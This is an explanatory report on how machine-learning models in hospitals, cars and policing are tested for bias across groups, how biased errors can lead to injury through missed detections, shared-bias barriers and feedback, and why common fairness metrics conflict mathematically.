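# Bias testing of machine-learning models in safety-critical uses, and how biased outputs cause harm

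## What bias, safety and testing mean here

Bias testing means checking whether a machine-learning model makes more mistakes, or different mistakes, for some groups of people than for others. A machine-learning model is a computer program that has learned from past examples how to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian, or whether two photographs show the same face. Hospitals, carmakers and police forces use such models, and a wrong prediction can leave a patient untreated, cause a car to hit a pedestrian or put an innocent person in jail.

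Developers usually report a model's quality as an average over everyone in a test. A small group contributes little to that average, so the figure can look excellent even when the model repeatedly fails that group. Bias testing needs statistics to find such failures and safety engineering to work out whether they will hurt anyone. The two fields developed separately, and the U.S. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers still have different methods, standards and cultures. They also use different vocabularies.

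### From input to decision

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. Developers gather a large set of examples and attach to each one a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. In an example from the National Academies, the label for a street photograph might be "pedestrian". Training adjusts the model until its answers come close to the labels. The trained model then gives each new, unlabeled input a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the case is to be positive.

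Somebody has to set a threshold to turn a model's score into a decision, and any case whose score reaches it counts as positive. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The model *f* turns the input *X* into a score, *R* = *f*(*X*), and the prediction is 1 if *R* ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, where τ is the threshold.

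Suppose a model puts an emergency patient's chance of serious illness at 0.35. With a threshold of 0.3 the patient goes to the front of the queue, but with a threshold of 0.4 the same patient waits. *Evaluating a classifier*, a teaching page from the Swiss university EPFL, says the threshold "is a choice". Lowering it catches more sick patients but also sends more healthy people to the front, and raising it does the reverse.

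To score a model's decisions, testers need the ground truth, a record of what was true of each person. Comparing the decisions with this record gives each case one of four outcomes. If a person is sick, the result is a hit when the model flags them and a miss when it doesn't. If a person is healthy, flagging them is a false alarm and not flagging them is a correct rejection.

### One model, two groups

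In this invented example, a model screens 1,000 people for a disease, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. One in ten people in each group has the disease.

| | Group A (900) | Group B (100) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Misses | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| False alarms | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Correct rejections | 783 | 87 | 870 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 91% | 95.5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 60% | 15% |
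| False positive rate | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, which here is 85 sick people flagged plus 870 healthy people not flagged, out of 1,000. The miss rate is the share of sick people the model fails to flag, which is 9 out of 90 in group A and 6 out of 10 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people the model wrongly flags, which here is the same in both groups.

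So a model with 95.5 percent accuracy misses most of the sick people in group B. This barely affects overall accuracy because group B is small and the disease is rare. Even within group B, the 87 healthy people correctly cleared keep accuracy at 91 percent. If the model had flagged nobody in group B, missing all ten sick people, overall accuracy would have fallen only to 95.4 percent. In a teaching example from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, only two of 100 patients are sick. A model that labelled all 100 healthy would be right 98 times but would miss both sick patients. The overall miss rate is a little more informative than accuracy, but at 15 percent it is still far below group B's miss rate of 60 percent.

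Real models show the same pattern, usually less starkly. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) examined a model that uses ambulance records from a German emergency department to sort patients by urgency. It missed 14 percent of the most urgent cases over the whole test set, 22 percent among children, and 33 percent among patients whose record gave no age. These figures are rough because many of the urgency labels in the data were wrong.

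A subgroup is a part of the population that shares one or more traits, such as children or patients without a recorded age. Disaggregated evaluation, the most common kind of bias test, reports a model's performance separately for each subgroup, as the table does. Testers must choose which error rates to compare, and their choice can change whether they find bias. A counterfactual test runs the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex, and compares the two outputs. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision changes. If changing "man" to "woman" alters the decision in 7 of 100 pairs, the flip rate is 7 percent. Testers can compute it without knowing which decision was right.

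### Disparity and bias

A disparity is the measured difference between subgroups. In the invented example, it is a 50-percentage-point difference in miss rate. Bias is a systematic difference, which a disparity may or may not reveal. In everyday speech the word implies a fault, but standards bodies use it neutrally. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". By that definition every model that sorts things into classes is biased, because sorting things means treating them differently. A narrower definition is more useful for bias testing, in which bias is a systematic difference in how a model's outputs or errors affect different groups of people.

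The word "systematic" excludes differences caused by chance. Group B has only ten sick members, so detecting one more of them would have lowered its miss rate from 60 to 50 percent. Roller and colleagues had this problem with another of their models, which predicts death in intensive care. They scored it from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the true cases with fewer false alarms. It scored 0.65 for men and 0.57 for women, and 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. A significance test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a gap, found a clear difference between White and Black patients but not between men and women.

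Even a gap that is not due to chance needs interpretation. In the same data, 9 percent of Black patients died, against 13 percent of patients overall. Scores on this scale tend to be lower for rarer events, so part of the gap may reflect the lower death rate rather than worse predictions. Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that where groups differ in their health, even the best possible model for each group will usually perform unequally across them. They therefore regard equal performance as an unreliable measure of fairness.

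### Hazard, harm and safety-critical use

To a safety engineer, harm means injury to people or damage to their health, and usually damage to property or the environment too. A hazard comes before harm. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used method of safety analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In its example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the plant's engineers don't control.

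A model's error can cause a hazard in this sense, but it is not itself a hazard. *Safety*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a hazard in which a delivery robot drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The cause may be a wrong output from the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller or faulty brakes. The robot may still hit no one, because the pavement happens to be empty.

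A barrier is anything between the error and the harm that may prevent the harm, such as a second sensor or a human check. Safety engineers rely on barriers because they do not expect any single part to be good enough. The National Academies committee compared an image-recognition program that was right 97 percent of the time with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. Barriers have to make up the difference. An engineer who does not notice a disparity might design them for the average miss rate in the table, 15 percent, when group B needs much stronger ones.

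Whether a model is safe therefore depends on how it is used. The same face-matching program can unlock a telephone or pick out a murder suspect. A safety-critical *use* is one in which a wrong output can lead to death, injury or a comparably grave harm, such as wrongful imprisonment. This report includes imprisonment because the National Academies' definition, which covers only physical harm to people, property or the environment, would leave out most police work. The Carnegie Mellon chapter uses a much broader definition that includes stress, financial loss and political polarisation, which would make nearly all software a safety matter.

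### Disparate, unfair, dangerous

People often treat a statistical disparity, an unfair one and a dangerous one as the same discovery. They come apart easily.

ISO/IEC shows that a biased system can be fair with the example of a university that hires people with the relevant qualifications far more often than people without them. This disparity is neither unfair nor dangerous, provided the university does not define "relevant" in a way that discriminates against some demographic group.

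In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) use methods from safety engineering to study "fairness hazards" in recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Borrowing these methods is sensible, but the harm is of a different kind. A hiring system that prefers candidates of one sex is unfair and deprives the people it rejects of something important, but it does not physically injure them. The researchers also stress that not every difference in treatment is unfair. That depends on the context, the purpose of the process, the applicable law and ethics, and the effects on the people concerned, and a table of error rates does not include this information.

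For a disparity that is dangerous without being unfair in the usual sense, consider clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, drove three 2023 car models at a pedestrian dummy in the dark to test their automatic emergency brakes, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one. The two failures could kill someone, yet the group at risk is whoever has put on reflective strips that evening, and no race, sex or age group is singled out. (Road workers, who wear similar strips every night, might reasonably call it unfair all the same. The boundary is not sharp.)

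A system can be dangerous without performing worse for one group than another. In night tests by the American motoring association AAA, pedestrian-braking systems avoided none of the impacts in 2019 and 60 percent of them in 2025, the AASHTO Journal reported in *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. A system that never stops for pedestrians fails equally in every subgroup, so it would pass a test that measured only differences between subgroups.

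Whether a disparity is a safety problem can depend on how the model is used. ISO/IEC's examples of harmful bias include voice assistants that fail to recognise people with speech impairments. This failure is unfair and exasperating at home, but on an emergency telephone line it could lead to a caller's death.

### Where bias enters

Bias can get into a model's outputs at four main points.

- Who is in the data: some groups may barely appear in it, as in the intensive-care records that Roller and colleagues used, where 2 percent of the patients were Asian and 71 percent White.
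- How traits are measured: a measurement can be less trustworthy for some people than for others, as when doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in frail patients who have little muscle.
- What the label records: the label may be wrong, as it was for about 30 percent of the German triage cases, or it may be a proxy label, which stands in for something harder to measure, such as cost in place of illness.
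- Where the model is used: a hospital, a city or a road at night may confront the model with people and conditions unlike those in its training data.

Several sources of bias usually operate in one system, and ISO/IEC warns that an analysis aimed at one of them is unlikely to uncover the rest. A shortage of data from a group, for example, does not by itself explain the intensive-care results. Black patients made up 9 percent of the data, compared with 3 percent for Hispanic patients and 2 percent for Asian patients, yet the model performed worse for Black patients than for either of the other groups. Collecting more data from a neglected group may therefore not close the gap.

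## How a skewed output becomes an injury

A model that misses more sick people in one group than in another does not injure anyone by itself. Other things have to go wrong too, and anyone who calls a biased model dangerous is assuming that they will. The argument has four premises:

1. The model's errors differ between groups.
2. The difference runs in the harmful direction for one of the groups.
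3. The barriers do not catch the extra errors.
4. An uncaught error has severe consequences.

If all four are true, that group is in more danger than other people. If any is false, the argument fails, although the system may still be dangerous for some other reason.

### Where the argument can fail

Some apparent differences in error may be noise, including the gap between men and women in the intensive-care model. A hospital that rebuilt that model to protect women might therefore be correcting a difference that does not exist.

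A real difference in error rates may also do no harm to the group with more errors. If a triage tool overrates the urgency of children's complaints, children get more false alarms than adults, but doctors see them sooner as a result. The adults are more likely to be harmed, because they wait longer.

Which direction of error is harmful depends on what people do with the output. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a tool that a Dutch hospital is developing to predict late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. Extra errors in either direction are dangerous for these babies, because a missed case delays treatment and a false alarm may lead doctors to start antibiotics, which have side effects.

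Barriers can keep a poor component from causing harm. The textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University illustrates this with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but they also make the explosion worse if it does, because the pressure will be higher. A valve that releases gas early makes even a thin-walled tank safe. Similarly, a model that often misses heart attacks in older patients may do them no harm if a doctor promptly examines every older patient regardless of its output.

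Finally, the consequences may be mild. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also studied text-to-image programs, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos. The possible losses they listed included creativity, diversity and reputation, but not life or health. A program that draws every surgeon as a man may well be unfair, but it won't physically injure the artist using it.

### Expected harm as a product

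The premises show whether a group is in extra danger but not how much. Safety engineers usually rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the severity of the harm. For a model's errors, it helps to split the likelihood into three parts:

expected harm to a group = exposure × error rate × chance that the error is not caught × severity

Exposure is the number of occasions on which an error could affect someone. For misses, it is the number of sick people whose care depends on the model. Exposure was zero when Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analysed the sepsis tool. It was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors did not use, so even a badly biased version could not have hurt a baby.

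In the invented example below, a triage tool screens 1,000 seriously ill patients from each of two groups. Human reviewers then check the patients the tool marked as not urgent. One in ten of the patients that both the tool and the reviewers miss dies as a result.

| | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | equal |
| Miss rate | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times |
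| Misses | 50 | 80 | 1.6 times |
| Share of misses that reviewers catch | 90% | 50% | |
| Uncaught misses | 5 (0.5%) | 40 (4%) | 8 times |
| Expected deaths | 0.5 | 4 | 8 times |

A bias test of the model alone would show that group B's miss rate is 1.6 times group A's, which might not alarm anyone. But reviewers fail to catch half of the model's misses in group B and only a tenth of those in group A, so after review group B's miss rate is eight times group A's. The unusual symptoms that cause the model to miss cases may also cause reviewers to miss them.

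Suppose the hospital can make only one repair. Retraining the tool until group B's miss rate is also 5 percent would still leave 25 of group B's patients undetected. Keeping the tool as it is and improving the reviews until they catch 90 percent of group B's misses would leave only 8. A test of the model would show that retraining had closed the gap and that better reviews had changed nothing, even though better reviews would save more lives.

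The multiplication is valid only if the reviewers' catch rate is measured on emergencies that the tool missed. Reviewers might catch 90 percent of ordinary emergencies in a training exercise but far fewer of the ones the tool misses, which are likely to be harder. The hospital has to measure this rate separately for each group.

### Five routes from error to injury

The most direct route to injury is a missed detection, in which the system fails to act because it has not recognised the person or illness. In 2018 an autonomous Uber SUV struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies committee recounts that the car's perception system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, which delayed braking. A detector that is worse at recognising one group of people could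 kill in the same way, although this crash is not evidence of such bias.

Machine learning makes such weaknesses likely. The National Academies committee explains that training tends to reduce the overall error rate by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones. When a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging model trained at a university hospital, cases that were rare in training may become common, and the error rate then rises. Misses are also hard to catch because they trigger no alarm, so someone has to recheck the people the model has cleared to find them.

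A false alarm causes harm when people act on it, as when a doctor gives a healthy baby antibiotics or police officers arrest an innocent person. Someone can usually check the output first, though that check has failed in some arrests based on face recognition. If a tool keeps raising false alarms about one group of patients, staff may also stop taking its alarms about that group seriously and miss real cases.

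Skewed scores can also send help to the wrong people when there is not enough for everyone. Suppose an emergency department ranks its waiting patients by score, and the scores are 0.1 too low for group B. A group B patient whose true risk is 0.40 gets a score of 0.30 and waits behind group A patients who are less ill. This does little harm on a quiet night, when there is a bed for everyone, but could be fatal on a busy one. The harm therefore depends on how many people are waiting and who they are, which a test that scores patients one at a time does not measure.

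A fourth route to injury is a barrier that shares the model's bias. Barriers work by adding independent conditions that must all occur before anyone gets hurt. Suppose two detectors each miss 8 percent of the pedestrians in some group. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian only 0.64 percent of the time. If they always miss the same people, the figure stays at 8 percent and the second detector doesn't help. Two cameras whose software learned from the same photographs may come close to this. A camera works better with radar or lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser light respectively, because they tend to fail for different reasons than cameras do.

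Some safety mechanisms are themselves built with machine learning. The National Academies committee describes a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. The car may use computer vision to check for fog or rain, and this check will also make errors. A human reviewer can also lose independence, for example by seeing the model's low score before examining the patient.

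The last route is feedback, in which a model's outputs shape the data that developers later use to train and test it. In the triage example, suppose the hospital never diagnoses the patients whom both the tool and the reviewers missed. Its records then list 5 seriously ill patients from group A and 40 from group B as not seriously ill. A new model trained on these records will underestimate how common serious illness is in group B.

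Testers who relied on the same records would also fail to see the bias. The records contain 995 seriously ill patients in group A, of whom the tool missed 45, or 4.5 percent, and 960 in group B, of whom it missed 40, or 4.2 percent. The tool would therefore appear to work slightly better for group B, although the true miss rates are 5 percent for group A and 8 percent for group B. In practice, some of the missed patients would come back sicker and get a diagnosis, so the records would be less misleading than this.

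### How engineers look for danger before testing

Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for these routes before anyone has measured an error rate. They can work forward from a possible mistake to its consequences, or backward from a harm to its possible causes.

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, works forward. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the procedure. The analysts list everything a system has to do and the ways in which each function could fail. For each failure they note the effect, the cause and the means of detecting it. They then give scores from 1 to 10 for how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a "risk priority number", and the analysts deal with the highest numbers first. (Rismani and colleagues give 10 to the failures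 that are most likely to be detected, but then a higher product would not mean a higher risk.)

These scores correspond roughly to severity, error rate and the chance that nobody catches the error. The procedure does not require separate scores for each group, so the analysts have to choose to do this. For the triage tool, they might score a miss in group A as 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a product of 72. A miss in group B might get 9, 5 and 6, for a product of 270. A single line for all patients would hide the difference. The scores are rough judgments, so 270 does not mean almost four times the risk of 72, but the analysts can use the products to decide where to look first.

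System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from the harm. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error, describes STPA's central idea, that accidents result from inadequate control of a system and not simply from a chain of broken parts. This challenges the harm product, which treats an accident as a chain of errors, first the model's and then the reviewer's. A triage tool and a nurse can each do exactly what the hospital expects and still leave a dying patient in the waiting room. STPA is better at finding such accidents, but it assumes the worst case and does not estimate likelihoods, so analysts still need something like the product to decide which danger is greatest.

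### A triage tool, step by step

A hospital might have a nurse enter each patient's age, symptoms and vital signs into a tool that returns an urgency score. The nurse would then decide where the patient goes in the queue. A System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of this arrangement has five steps.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury, and the hazard is that a patient with a life-threatening condition waits longer than the condition allows. They also draw a boundary around what the hospital can control, which includes the threshold, the staffing and the waiting-room rules, but not the number of ambulances that arrive.

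They then draw a diagram of who controls what. Managers set rules for the nurse, and the nurse controls the queue. The nurse gets information back from the tool's scores, repeat examinations and perhaps the patients' final diagnoses. The tool's place in the diagram depends on the rules. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires doctors to follow an alert system, the system in effect controls the doctors, even if everyone calls it decision support.

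In the third step the analysts take each action in the diagram and consider how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities. For the action "mark this patient as urgent", they might write:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The nurse does not take it | An 85-year-old is having a heart attack without chest pain, gets a low score and joins the ordinary queue |
| The nurse takes it wrongly | A child with a mild fever gets an inflated score and takes the last monitored bed |
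| The nurse takes it too late | A patient speaks little English, and the nurse learns of the worst symptom only when a relative arrives |
| The nurse ends it too soon | A patient's pulse settles for a few minutes, the score falls and the nurse stops close monitoring |

A full entry also states the context in which the action is unsafe. An analyst may find bias here by asking which patients have heart attacks that look unlike the textbook cases, but will miss it by writing only "a patient is having a heart attack."

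The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. The 85-year-old may have scored low because the training data included too few patients of that age. The hospital may have chosen a threshold that works well on average but badly for the very old. The nurse may believe that the tool is equally reliable at every age, because nothing on the screen suggests otherwise. If nobody tells the nurse the final diagnoses, that belief is unlikely to change. A bias test could reveal the low scores and the effect of the threshold, but not the nurse's mistaken belief or the lack of feedback on diagnoses.

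In the last step, the analysts turn these explanations into requirements. They might require nurses to re-examine patients over 80 every 15 minutes, and managers to send the nurses a weekly list of final diagnoses. They might also require that the nurse and the tool together miss no more than 1 percent of life-threatening conditions in patients over 80. From that requirement, testers know which subgroup to test, which error to count, and that they must include the nurse in the test. The counterfactual tests of language models described in a later section cover only the model.

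### What researchers found when they tried these methods

There is still little evidence that hazard analysis works for machine learning. In a 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems. The interviewers explained two hazard-analysis methods, one of them failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in about five minutes each and asked for first impressions. The practitioners liked the structure of both methods but noted that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a model. They also found it hard to score the likelihood of harms that nobody had seen yet. "So you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely," one researcher said. Several thought companies would not adopt either method without changing how they reward staff, because product teams earn credit for launches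 and a long analysis delays them.

The practitioners were giving opinions on methods they had only just learned about. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) went further and applied both methods, unaltered, to the development and use of text-to-image models. They examined how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the image model with other models, and how artists use the result. Each analysis of a stage took 10 to 12 hours. The researchers found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, even though they had little information about how the models worked internally, so the methods may also help people who have to assess a product bought from another company.

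The sepsis study is the most relevant to physical harm. Its analysts listed inadequate fairness testing as a hazard and linked it to the loss of a baby's life. They described how developers who tune a model for overall accuracy could leave it worse at early detection or unfair to some groups of patients. They also argued that an alert model could pass a fairness or accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusts it too much or misreads it.

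The researchers reasoned out all of these scenarios, and none is an observed injury. In each study the first author did most of the analysis, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' views and assumptions. They recommend that several different analysts do the work and compare their lists. None of the three studies tested whether hazard analysis prevents more injuries than an ordinary bias test, so the case for using it in machine learning rests mostly on its record in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

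### A target for each situation

The National Academies committee reached a similar view of what developers need to change, though it wrote mainly about vehicles, robots and infrastructure and said little about bias between groups of people. It wants systems to act cautiously when a component's output is uncertain. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and get a better look.

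The National Academies committee recommends that developers divide a system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. They can then require a lower error rate in scenarios where a mistake would do more harm, and collect enough training data to achieve it. A separate team gathers its own data and checks each scenario. This prevents training from improving average performance by making the system worse in rare situations.

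A developer can treat subgroups in the same way, with "heart attack in a patient over 80" as one of the scenarios. But the catalogue grows quickly, and every scenario needs its own test data.

Passing such tests would not prove that the system is safe in use. The National Academies committee found large gaps in how researchers test machine-learning models, and even larger ones in how they test whole systems in real use. It therefore wants monitoring to continue after a system goes into service. Under its proposal, developers would have to report crashes and near misses to an independent body, which would analyse the causes. Such reports would help identify bias only if they recorded who was affected.

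### Is unequal risk a safety problem?

Someone could accept this account of how errors cause harm and still deny that bias is a safety problem. Suppose that before the hospital introduced its triage tool, nurses working alone failed to recognise 6 percent of the seriously ill patients in each group. With the tool and the reviewers, the figure is 0.5 percent in group A and 4 percent in group B. If one in ten of these failures leads to a death, total deaths among 1,000 seriously ill patients from each group fall from 12 to 4.5. Both groups are safer than before, but group B has gained less. On this view, its members may have a legitimate complaint about justice, but not about safety, and a hospital that withdrew the tool until the groups were equal would be letting people die.

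This argument has support in how engineers define safety. According to the National Academies committee, a system is safe when its risk is below the "tolerable risk", the level that society accepts in the circumstances. This definition does not require the risk to be equal across groups. If both groups are well below the tolerable level, the remaining difference between them is a question of justice rather than safety.

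However, the objection holds only if "safer than before" means "safe enough". Suppose the hospital and its regulator have agreed to tolerate uncaught misses in up to 2 percent of seriously ill patients, and nine in ten seriously ill patients belong to group A. The overall rate is then 0.85 percent, well within the limit, but group B's rate is twice the limit. Safety engineers have good reason not to accept the average here. The National Academies committee concluded that machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because they discount rare events, and that they need verified accuracy across the whole range of conditions in which they operate. For a triage tool, those conditions include seriously ill patients from group B.

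The hospital also has to check that the tool has made every group safer. Nurses may examine patients less closely once they have a tool to rely on. If they used to miss 3 percent of seriously ill patients in both groups, the change to 0.5 percent in group A and 4 percent in group B would be an improvement overall but would leave group B worse off. The hospital could detect this only by comparing each group's figures from before and after the tool was introduced.

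The comparison with the past also leaves out the hospital's other current options. Better reviews would reduce the failure rate in group B from 4 percent to 0.8 percent without making anyone in group A worse off, so the hospital does not have to choose between withdrawing the tool and accepting the higher rate.

Justice also affects where the limit is set. No calculation can determine how much risk is tolerable, and the committee says that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to decide this together. If the people who would bear the most risk are left out, the others may agree to a limit they would not accept for themselves.

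## Which error rates to compare

A hospital that sets a limit on risk has to decide which error the limit applies to. For example, a requirement to miss no more than 1 percent of life-threatening conditions in patients over 80 limits misses but not false alarms. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 measures of fairness in 42 studies. Six of these measures cover the main ideas.

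| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (hits + false alarms) / everyone, the same in each group | 12% | 7% |
| Equal miss rates | misses / (hits + misses), the same in each group | 10% | 60% |
| Equalized odds | equal miss rates, and false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) also the same | 10% and 3.3% | 60% and 3.3% |
| Equal predictive value | hits / (hits + false alarms), the same in each group | 75% | 57% |
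| Calibration within groups | of the people in each group with score *r*, a share *r* are real cases | needs the scores | needs the scores |
| Worst-group performance | the highest miss rate in any group, kept below a limit | | 60% |

The last two columns apply the formulas to the invented disease screen from the first section, in which one in ten people in each group was sick.

### What each measure detects and overlooks

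Testers can compare selection rates without ground truth, because they only have to count how many people in each group the model flagged. The comparison can therefore reveal that a model passes over a group even when the records are too skewed to show it. Matos and colleagues suggest that this check might have caught an American model that used the cost of care as a proxy label and underestimated how ill Black patients were. But the count does not show whether the model flagged the right people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a decision-maker could accept qualified people from one group and an equal share of unqualified people from another. Equal selection rates can even force mistakes. If a disease affects 5 percent of one group and 15 percent of another, a model that flags 10 percent of each must miss at least a third of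 the sick people in the second.

Equal miss rates, which Hardt and colleagues call "equal opportunity", matter most where the main danger is an undetected case. The measure does not include false alarms. A model that flags everyone has a miss rate of zero in every group, but a hospital that relied on it would admit healthy people unnecessarily.

Equalized odds covers both errors. Auditors often reduce it to a single number, as in this formula from *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models:

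equalized odds difference = max(|TPR<sub>a</sub> − TPR<sub>b</sub>|, |FPR<sub>a</sub> − FPR<sub>b</sub>|)

TPR is the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the model flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. FPR is the false positive rate. The disease screen scores 50 percentage points because of its misses, which endanger sick people. A model that flagged every sick person, but also flagged half the healthy people in one group and none of those in the other, would score 50 too, and its errors would endanger healthy people instead. Matos and colleagues advise against using equalized odds for clinical models, although it is popular, partly because the combined figure is hard to interpret.

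The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are real cases. If it is lower for one group, doctors or police who trust every flag equally will treat more healthy people or arrest more innocent people in that group for each real case they find. PPV doesn't count anyone the model didn't flag, so a model could have a perfect PPV while missing nearly all the sick people.

A gap in predictive value can also appear when everyone faces the same standard. Suppose police search any driver whose chance of carrying drugs is at least 20 percent. In one group, every driver above that threshold has a 30 percent chance, and in the other, every driver above it has a 60 percent chance. Searches will succeed twice as often in the second group, which makes it look as though officers search the first group on weaker grounds. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.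 Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in practice (*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, 2016). Their alternative test estimates the threshold that officers applied to each group.

Checking calibration within groups detects scores that are too high or too low for some groups, which is the danger when a hospital ranks patients by score. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. A judge who used the same cutoff score for both could detain a woman and release a man who was more likely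 to reoffend.

A calibrated score may still be useless. If 10 percent of patients in group B are seriously ill, a triage tool could give every patient in the group a score of 0.10. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish a patient with a heart attack from one with a sprained ankle. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could discriminate while keeping its scores calibrated, by basing its risk estimates only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history.

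Worst-group performance is the only one of the six measures that does not require groups to be equal. It suits a limit on tolerable risk because it shows whether any group exceeds that limit. Matos and colleagues likewise favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group over parity at all costs, but they urge caution with worst-group measures because a few unlucky misses in a very small group can decide the result. The measure also does not detect inequality below the limit. With a limit of 2 percent, a model passes even if it misses 1.9 percent of cases in one group and 0.1 percent in another.

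### Why the measures conflict

No developer can usually satisfy all of these measures at once, and simple arithmetic explains why. Take *N* people, of whom a share *p*, the base rate, are real cases. The model makes TPR · *p* · *N* hits. Since PPV is the share of flags that are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every hit. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the (1 − *p*) · *N* people who are not cases gives the false positive rate:

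FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · TPR

Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that if two groups have different base rates, a model with the same predictive value in both cannot also have equal miss rates and equal false positive rates. Here is an invented case with 1,000 people in each group, a TPR of 90 percent and a PPV of 60 percent:

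| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
| Real cases | 100 | 300 |
| Hits | 90 | 270 |
| False alarms | 60 | 180 |
| People who are not cases | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 25.7% |

Suppose a regulator orders the developer to bring group B's false positive rate down to 6.7 percent. If the developer can build a more accurate model for group B and keep its true positive rate at 90 percent, the predictive value rises to 85 percent, and flagged people in the two groups are no longer equally likely to be sick. If the predictive value has to stay at 60 percent, the model can find only 70 of the 300 sick people in group B, which would raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 77 percent.

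Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) had proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, which applies to the scores themselves and needs no threshold. They set three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for real cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. Call those two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

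*p* = *p* · *x* + (1 − *p*) · *y*, and therefore *y* = (1 − *x*) · *p*/(1 − *p*)

This can hold for two different values of *p* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the model must be certain and right about everybody. A model can therefore meet all three conditions only when the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

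Both papers responded to a public dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that its predictive value was the same for both races. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova found recorded reoffending rates of 51 percent among Black defendants and 39 percent among white defendants. Putting those rates into the equation, with equal PPV and equal TPR, makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also detected a larger share of the Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio further. (The records may themselves be skewed, since they depend on whom the police arrest.)

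The theorem does not explain every gap in error rates. In the disease screen, the base rate was 10 percent in both groups, so differing base rates cannot be why the model missed 60 percent of the sick people in group B. When testers find a difference in false positive rates, they can use the equation to calculate how much of it the base rates would produce if PPV and TPR were equal, before they attribute the difference to the theorem.

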